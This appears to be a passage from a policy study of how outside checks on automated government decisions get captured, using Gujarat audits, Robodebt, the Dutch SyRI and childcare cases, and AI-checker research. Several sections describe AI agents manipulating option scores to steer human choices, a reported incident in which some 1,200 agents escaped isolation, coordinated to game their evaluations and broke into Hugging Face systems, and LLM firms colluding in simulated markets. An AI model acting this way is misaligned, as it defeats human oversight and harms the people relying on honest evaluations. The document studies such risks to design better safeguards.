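### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and send the readings to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But a proper audit of a typical textile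 factory cost around 40,000 rupees, and a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300), so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board. Their sample was the 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that came under the rule. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

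- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

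Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports in both groups with independent measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
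| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as the benefits controller files just enough debts as "unproven" to reach the limit of 100. The colleges found no such cluster, which is evidence against innocent explanations, such as factories cleaning up only as much as they must. They measured 59% of the factories above the dust limit, whereas the auditors had reported only 7%.

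Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not depend on finding auditors with the ethical motives that Hurwicz's intervenors have.

Factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own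 inspectors found more than ten times the permitted amount, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times that amount.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system raise the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues have good evidence, though, that those readings were genuine. The new system also did little about bypass. Each year, roughly 30% of the factories filed no audit. Some had closed or said the rule did not apply to them, but others risked the penalty.

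### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

The experiment can't show the designer of a check for the benefits agency which of the four parts produced the results. Every factory in the new system got all four, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately.

The parts also depend on one another. If the fee rises but nobody rechecks the readings, auditors can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If colleges recheck the readings but factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If auditors are independent but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, they have a reason to invent readings.

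Auditors in the new system began to receive a bonus for accuracy only in the second year. When it began, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to what auditors reported under the old system. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The backchecks probably mattered too, since they did much the same job as Rahman's secret tests, with ordinary variation in pollution in place of the cash missing from the till.

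In a comparable package for the benefits agency, a court office would choose the reviewer by lot, the fee would come from a separate budget, and a second body would recount a fifth of the files. A legislature that adopted only the lottery could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work. The full package seems affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat package cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they describe these figures as far from definitive.

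The experiment also had the support of the authority in charge. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the pollution board sought out researchers in 2009 because it distrusted the audits. The results are therefore strong evidence about protecting a checker from the party it checks when the authority above both wants the truth. They are less useful if the ministry above the benefits agency also wants policy C.

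### People who review an algorithm's advice

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to report it. A caseworker who approves an algorithm's decisions may be unable to catch its mistakes even when they want to.

By the early 2020s, many governments required a person to review their algorithms' decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they rested on the assumption that people could do this job, although the evidence suggested that people could not. He also argued that requiring human review can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

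Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could neither identify an algorithm's wrong recommendations nor improve them. He concludes that people should monitor AI only where tests of that specific case have shown that their monitoring prevents harm.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a much larger experiment in 2023 and published its full report in January 2025. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 528 people in Italy and Germany first spent five minutes adding up numbers and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score.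 It favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic one. The last group's instructions included a warning that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination.

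The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. Reviewers who can override a machine can use that power to act on their own prejudices. A human check on the benefits controller could likewise remove some of its errors while adding others.

The professionals may have chosen deliberately to follow the generic AI. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and the generic version predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A caseworker whose agency wants to save money faces a similar conflict. The experiment shows that these reviewers did not act as a check, but it does not show whether they could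 have done so with different incentives.

The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with continuous monitoring of results and giving reviewers data on their own past decisions. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them, so their effect is unknown. Planting files with known errors would show how many wrong debt notices the caseworkers stop. Without such a test, a caseworker's signature is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the notice.

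### A written ban and an enforced one

An agency could also write the limit into the controller's instructions and hope it obeys. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two goods and decide in every round how much of each to produce. The more they produce, the lower the price. Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can see past prices and quantities, and they may learn to divide the market so that each sells only one good.

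The simulation follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms can earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output. Each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheaper good is the other's more expensive one. If both firms sell both goods, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each drops its more expensive good, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, while buyers pay higher prices.

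Write Δπ for this extra profit, p for the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty and S for the expected size of the penalty. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

pS ≥ Δπ.

This resembles the condition for an honest checker in Tirole's model, but here it applies to the checked party. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of the round's profit, or 630 on a profit of 1,800. With these numbers, this fine deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes.

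Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a separate program enforced a "governance graph", a public file that listed each firm's standings (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the evidence needed to move a firm from one to another. One part of the program looked for signs of collusion in the market data, such as one firm dominating a good. Another part imposed the penalties and recorded every step. Firms that stopped colluding could regain good standing.

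| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, collusion was somewhat worse with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested. It did so through repeated penalties, which brought the firms back when they drifted towards collusion. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

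The researchers graded collusion by the same two features that the enforcement program looked for: firms that specialised in one good and goods that one firm dominated. This is a problem because the firms may have learned partly to avoid the pattern that triggered fines. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines themselves account for some of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the fixed thresholds, but they leave testing this to later work.

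The enforcer was also not under attack. The firms could choose quantities but could not edit the public file, sell outside the market or supply their own evidence, since the data came from the market. The program deducted fines automatically and did not use a language model that someone could persuade. The experiment therefore excluded most of the ways the enforcer could be captured. It shows how much an external check can achieve once it is independent, but it doesn't test whether such a check would stay independent.

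### Tests against an agent that steers the choice

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, did put their check under attack. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and their concern is close to the problem of pre-selected options. An AI agent can obey every rule about what it does and still determine the outcome, because it chooses which options people see and how it describes them.

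Their design takes most of that power away. A separate program draws up the list of options, and the agent may only score them and give reasons. A second program removes options that break a rule or fall below a minimum score, keeps a variety of the rest, and makes the final selection partly by lottery. The system fixes the lottery's random numbers before the agent scores the options but reveals them only afterwards, so the agent cannot adapt its scores to them. The people who decide then see arguments for and against each option, in random order.

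The team tested this on 15 tasks from fraud detection, payment systems and business reviews, using five kinds of attack. An attack counted as a success if it biased what the human saw without triggering a block. With every protection on, the attacks succeeded in 45% of runs. Across all the versions of the system that the team tried, success rates ranged from 0%, for attempts to influence the order of the options, to 83%, for one way of manipulating the scores. Manipulating scores generally worked much better than manipulating the accompanying arguments.

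Two versions with stricter requirements stopped every attack, but only because they blocked every option. They resemble the monitor that enforces any safety property by letting nothing happen.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that their design limits the agent's influence without removing it, since the agent can make a favoured option more likely but can't guarantee it. That may be good enough for a single decision. It is less reassuring for an agency that makes many. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 45% and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is about 95%. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the team ran most combinations of attack and protection only a few times.

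The team did not test whether the agent could leave out an option, reasoning that the design gives it no way to. That is a fair argument about the agent, but somebody has to write the program that draws up the list, and a director who wants policy C could have policy A left off.

The tests also assume that the agent cannot change the rules, break the cryptography, or tamper with outside systems such as the source of random numbers. They assume that it doesn't cooperate with other agents and that nobody corrupts or manipulates the person who makes the final decision. Without these assumptions, the results might be much worse.

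A check that is secure against one AI agent may not be secure against hundreds that share what they have learned. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation worked.

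### Checkers that make the same mistakes

As with the two gates above, a second checker helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first one's. Suppose each checker misses a share p of bad proposals, and write ρ for the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Both miss the same proposal with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each misses 5%, the first term is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term adds 2.85%, so together they miss 3.1%.

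| Correlation between the misses | Share that both miss | Number missed out of 1,000 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker catches only 38% of the bad proposals the first one missed. To bring the share that both miss back down to 0.25%, each checker would have to miss about 0.4% of bad proposals instead of 5%.

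Language models seem to share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

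Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and found that the overlap increases as models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. A checker built on a model that closely resembles the controller may therefore be too lenient, even if nobody has tried to influence it.

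The 60% in the study by Kim and colleagues measures how often wrong answers agreed. Giving the same wrong answer in a test is different from missing the same violation, so these results do not show that the correlation between two AI checkers is 0.6. Finding the correlation for a particular pair requires testing that pair. An outside body could give both checkers the same 1,000 bad files. If the first misses 50 and the second misses 31 of those 50, the pair belongs in the third row of the table.

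Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. Recording judgements separately stops one reviewer from copying another's mistake. Using different operators and model families probably helps too, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps less with the most capable models. It may be better to combine checks that work in different ways. For example, a short program could recalculate each debt while a person telephones a sample of claimants, who could identify income records that belong to someone else, an error the recalculation wouldn't detect. Such a combination would also be less exposed to the correlated failures that Rost describes.

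### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

A checker may also be less capable than the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this becomes a problem. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI system that tries to get past it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the ratings used to predict results in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

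They considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They estimated how often this oversight would succeed in four games, given a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
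| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Even the best of them is far too low for a check on its own, since it would fail about half the time. Debate may do better than the other games because the overseer hears from both sides and only has to judge which argument is stronger. This would be a reason to let claimants' groups argue against the controller before the checker decides.

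The estimates come from games in which the overseer has to rely on its judgement, and they used 2025 models, which were weaker than current ones. The estimates don't apply to exact tests such as checking a proof or recalculating a debt, but the gap in ability could matter a great deal if the checker had to judge the controller's forecast of how a new policy will work.

How much a checker has to catch also depends on how often the controller misbehaves. Suppose an agency can choose between a controller that cheats on 1% of its tasks and one that cheats on 60%, and its checker misses 5% of the cheating. Over 10,000 tasks, the first controller would cheat 100 times, and the checker would miss 5 cases. The second would cheat 6,000 times, and the checker would miss 300. Adding a second checker whose misses had a 0.6 correlation with the first's would only reduce the 300 to 186. In this example,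 the choice of controller matters far more than the second checker.

An agency would find it hard to estimate such rates in advance, because a model may cheat more or less often in the agency's work than in a test, and a model that rarely cheats may do so where cheating is hardest to detect. An AI checker might also cut corners on its own task instead of reading the files.

### What short experiments cannot show about lasting institutions

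A check on government may have to work for decades. Even the field experiment in Gujarat lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects might weaken later, for example if the colleges that do the backchecks start colluding with the auditors.

A short trial can reveal little about slow capture. Suppose a checker has a 2% chance of being captured each year. It has about a 96% chance of staying independent through a two-year trial, so the trial will probably find nothing wrong. Over 30 years, its chance of being captured is about 45%. To distinguish a risk of 2% a year from one of 0.2%, researchers would have to follow many similar institutions for a long time.

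Experiments also hold the rules fixed, whereas governments change them. Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, and its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who audits which factory. This removes one way to influence the checker. But J-PAL's account of the reform includes no later measurement of the auditors' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the 80% fall in false reports has lasted.

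India's national rules on environmental audits, issued in 2025, kept some parts of the package and left others open. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains that the rules assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have a financial stake. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails as long as the official gives written reasons and a senior officer approves. This may help correct an auditor's mistake, but it also gives the government a lawful way to set aside an honest audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. The central fund for paying auditors was one of the four parts tested in Gujarat, and the experiment can't show what happens without it.

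It is also uncertain how far results about people apply to AI checkers. Törnberg notes that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, while someone can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. An auditor in Gujarat who filed false reports risked losing a certificate and years of future income. A language model has no comparable career to lose, and its supplier can offer the same model again under another name. Törnberg therefore wants to hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for what their agents do, and to keep records of which model made each decision. Under this approach, a company supplying a benefits checker would lose its contract if backchecks exposed false verdicts. He also proposes experiments in which matched groups of AI agents work under different rules. These could run for many simulated years at little cost, but they would not include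 the people who own the agents and can rewrite the rules.

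## Automated decisions in government and the bodies meant to stop them

Governments have run automated systems for years under officials who could change the rules and had reasons to dislike outside checks. The best-documented case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which closely resembles the invented benefits agency. Robodebt had a savings target, software that calculated debts, and several outside bodies that could have stopped it.

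### How Robodebt calculated debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through the scheme.

The size of a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the department used tax records that covered much longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the income in those records evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

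Suppose Maria earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The system averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, although she owes nothing.

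The department asked people to explain such differences. If they didn't send enough information, it treated the calculated sum as a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Some of the benefits dated back to 2010, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years before.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, but the government could not lawfully demand it based on averaging alone.

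### Five years of warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with that law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services also had its own evidence that year that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the result of a manual calculation.

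The next check was Cabinet. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that later examined the scheme. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a brief that included his department's advice that the law would have to change. By 3 March, officials had written a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and falsely stated that income assessment would stay the same. Cabinet approved it. The Commission found that Morrison should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared, and that by not asking, he allowed the proposal to mislead Cabinet. Morrison rejects these findings. Like a reference monitor, Cabinet had to work from the records it received.

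People who received the letters could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Its members began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings that explained why the debts were unlawful, according to a later minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

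Human Services neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its practice. Each ruling settled one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep sending the same letters to everyone else. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second level and made the reasoning public. As The Canberra Times reports in *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the lack of appeals had protected the government from bad publicity. Outsiders can hardly detect this way of ignoring a verdict, because the department didn't have to disobey any single ruling.

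The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling. In her defence, she said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year, or fewer than three a month.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Ombudsman relied on the departments for information. In *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally given the Ombudsman misleading answers. After the Ombudsman's report, officials told a later minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately.

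In February 2019 the Ombudsman sent Human Services a draft of a second report, with a section on whether the scheme was lawful. The head of the department replied that the legal position was "not uncertain", which the Royal Commission later found misleading, and the Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised that a woman challenging her debt in the Federal Court had good prospects of winning, but the department did not tell the Ombudsman.

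That lawsuit and another one in June ended the scheme. The government tried to avoid a Federal Court judgment, which would have been public and hard to confine to one person. It recalculated the first woman's debt within days of her filing the case. But the lawsuit also led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In that opinion, which arrived on 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General rejected averaging as a sufficient basis for a debt. The minister learned of it five weeks later, and on 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaging alone. This was about five years after the first legal advice and 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

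### What the inquiries found later

In 2021 the government settled a class action for $112 million, on top of refunding the money it had collected. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after uncovering thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. In the report's preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

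With these documents, some of the claimants sought to reopen the settlement, now alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The allegation never went to trial, though Beach considered it stronger for the period from 2017 onwards. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above what the government had hoped to save. People who asked for an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

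The same events looked like carelessness in 2021 and much more like capture in 2023, after an inquiry had used its power to demand documents. Outsiders who suspect that someone has captured a check usually lack that power.

Holding individuals to account took longer still. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought doing so would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It began an investigation in April 2025 and found in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was the deputy secretary who had misled the Ombudsman. The other was a manager at Human Services who had misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The commission referred neither to prosecutors,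 because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address specific ways a check can be captured. The Commission called for important first-level tribunal rulings on benefits to be published, and for a system to bring them to senior officials' attention, which would make the rulings harder to ignore. It also recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, which would help protect the evidence, and asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. But in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of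 automated decisions.

### Two Dutch systems

In the Netherlands, one outside check came late and another worked, at about the same time and under the same government.

The check came late in the case of Dutch childcare benefits. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to score applications so that officials could examine the riskiest ones. Among other factors, the program considered whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

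The program helped choose whom to examine, but most of the financial damage came from the rule that officials applied afterwards. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000, but had proof of paying only €11,500. The tax office would demand the whole €10,000 back instead of reducing the allowance to match the missing €500. It wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them for debts of this kind, and many lost their savings or homes.

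Parents could go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had accepted that the law required all-or-nothing repayment. In March 2017, a legal adviser inside the tax office warned that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly, and the national ombudsman criticised the office that August. The Council of State changed its interpretation only in October 2019, after journalists and a few members of parliament had taken up the parents' cause. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

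The check that worked ended SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system that linked files from several public bodies, including data on work, taxes, housing and benefits, and listed people it rated as worth investigating for fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities had used it.

As a check on SyRI, public bodies had to apply to the minister before using it, and a national steering group advised on each application. But The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) states that a ministry official chaired the group and that its members came largely from the bodies that could apply. The authorities did not tell people individually that they were on a list, so few could have complained.

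In March 2018 a group of civil rights organisations and two individuals sued the state over the SyRI legislation, and a trade union federation joined them. Philip Alston, the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, warned the court in a brief of the threat to poor people's rights, according to the American Society of International Law. In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that SyRI's use was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion, and held that the legislation therefore had no binding effect.

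| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Savings | Recovering allowances and fighting fraud | Finding fraud |
| Checks | Cabinet, tribunal, ombudsman, courts | Courts, ombudsman, data protection authority | Steering group, data protection authority, courts |
| Early warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | Legal adviser and ombudsman, 2017 | Data protection authority, on a forerunner that began in 2005 |
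| What stopped it | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's opinion, November 2019 | A change in the highest court's case law, October 2019 | A court ruling, February 2020 |
| Routes of capture | Evidence from the checked party, influenced checker, ignored verdict | Ignored verdict, in the case of the ombudsman | Influenced checker, in the case of the steering group |

Part of the difference lies in what the claimants asked the courts to judge. While the parents each contested their own debt, as Australians did at the tribunal, the organisations contested the legislation behind SyRI, so one victory ended the whole system. The organisations also had lawyers and did not owe the state money.

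Secrecy had opposite effects in the two cases. When parents asked for their files, officials gave them largely blacked-out pages, which made it harder for them to show that a demand was wrong. The organisations didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly listed anyone, because the state's failure to show how the system worked was a reason to rule against the state. This is a strong advantage for a check, because an operator that hides evidence is more likely to lose.

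The standard each court applied also mattered. The Council of State asked whether a strict law required the demands and thought it did, while the court in The Hague tested the law itself against a treaty. Dutch courts may not test acts of parliament against the constitution, but they can refuse to apply an act that violates a treaty. The Council of State's long delay therefore looks more like a mistaken reading of a harsh law than like capture, although the harm to the parents was the same.

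SyRI is the clearest case here of a court stopping a system before it did harm on the scale of the other two. The system had already had a basis in law for six years when the court ruled, but public bodies had launched only five projects under that law. The ruling did not establish whether SyRI's lists were accurate, and it left the government free to propose a more transparent system.

### Albania's AI minister

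In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a piece of software called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella, whose avatar is a woman in traditional dress, became state minister for AI, in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

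Diella's legal authority is much narrower than the title of minister suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so a human minister remains answerable. Opposition politicians called the appointment potentially unconstitutional, and legal experts said that Diella's status needed clarification, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*. In the government's reply, a speech to parliament, the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

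Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain about 36,600 documents. Procurement decisions were to move from the ministries to Diella step by step. According to Tirfax News, Rama said that AI would handle 95% of the procurement process and that the system would be fully operational by the end of 2026. Brojka's May policy paper, *AI in public Procurement* (2026), still describes procurement as a task that Rama had said Diella would take on. So there is good evidence that an AI system helps issue certificates in Albania, but little evidence that one awards public contracts.

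The National Agency for Information Society, the state body that runs the portal, built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging public tenders. The suspicion concerns the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions. Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on software to end corruption because it can't be bribed. Whoever configures the software can write a tender's criteria so that only one company meets them, and the software would select that company by applying the criteria correctly.

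Bidders in Albania can normally take complaints to a Public Procurement Commission and then to court. Those bodies could review a tender that Diella had scored only if they received the criteria, the bids and a record of how the software had compared them. When Rama announced the appointment, the government had not yet defined who would oversee Diella. It has since faced a lawsuit on a separate issue, the actor Anila Bisha's claim that she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for the minister, as Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

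### Checks on public-sector AI in Britain

Two British reports from September 2026 describe checks in a country that has many regulators and is buying AI quickly. In *AI in the Public Sector*, the campaign organisation Open Rights Group criticised how public bodies choose and use AI. According to the group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the public sector has about 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. The government has claimed that AI could save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year, so the objective is explicit and quantified, as it was in Robodebt.

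The checks are much less definite. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many existing laws may apply to AI but that the overall picture is "patchy and confused". Several regulators deal with parts of the problem, but none coordinates the work. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, so they have no reason to complain. The committee also found that companies that develop AI have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use it. A public body may then be liable for a system it cannot explain.

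The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. A single regulator would be easier for complainants to find and less able to turn them away by saying that another body is responsible. It could also be a single target for capture, and Open Rights Group warns that large technology companies already lobby successfully for the state to use more of their products. Laffont and Martimort's work on divided regulators suggests keeping the existing bodies and giving the new one the power to fill the gaps between them. Britain has tried neither approach, so their effects are unknown.

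Open Rights Group also argues that court rulings against particular systems cannot solve the wider problems with the technology. Robodebt supports this for individual appeals, since the tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging while the letters kept going out. But the SyRI case shows that a court can do considerably more when organisations can challenge the legal basis of a whole system. To do that, they have to know that the system exists, and in Britain they often do not.

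### The checks that leave no record

These cases can't show how often checks work, because governments hold inquiries into failures. If Human Services had accepted the 2014 legal advice, Robodebt would have been a rejected proposal, and nobody would cite it as a success for government lawyers.

Suppose officials propose 100 unlawful systems and checks stop 90 of them before launch. Of the ten that go ahead, three lead to public inquiries. A study of those inquiries would find that the checks failed in every case, although they worked 90% of the time. The records can also make checks look more effective than they are, because they omit the seven unlawful systems that launched without leading to an inquiry. Niu finds that states with more digital government have fewer recorded AI failures, but they may not have fewer actual failures, since some may go unrecorded.

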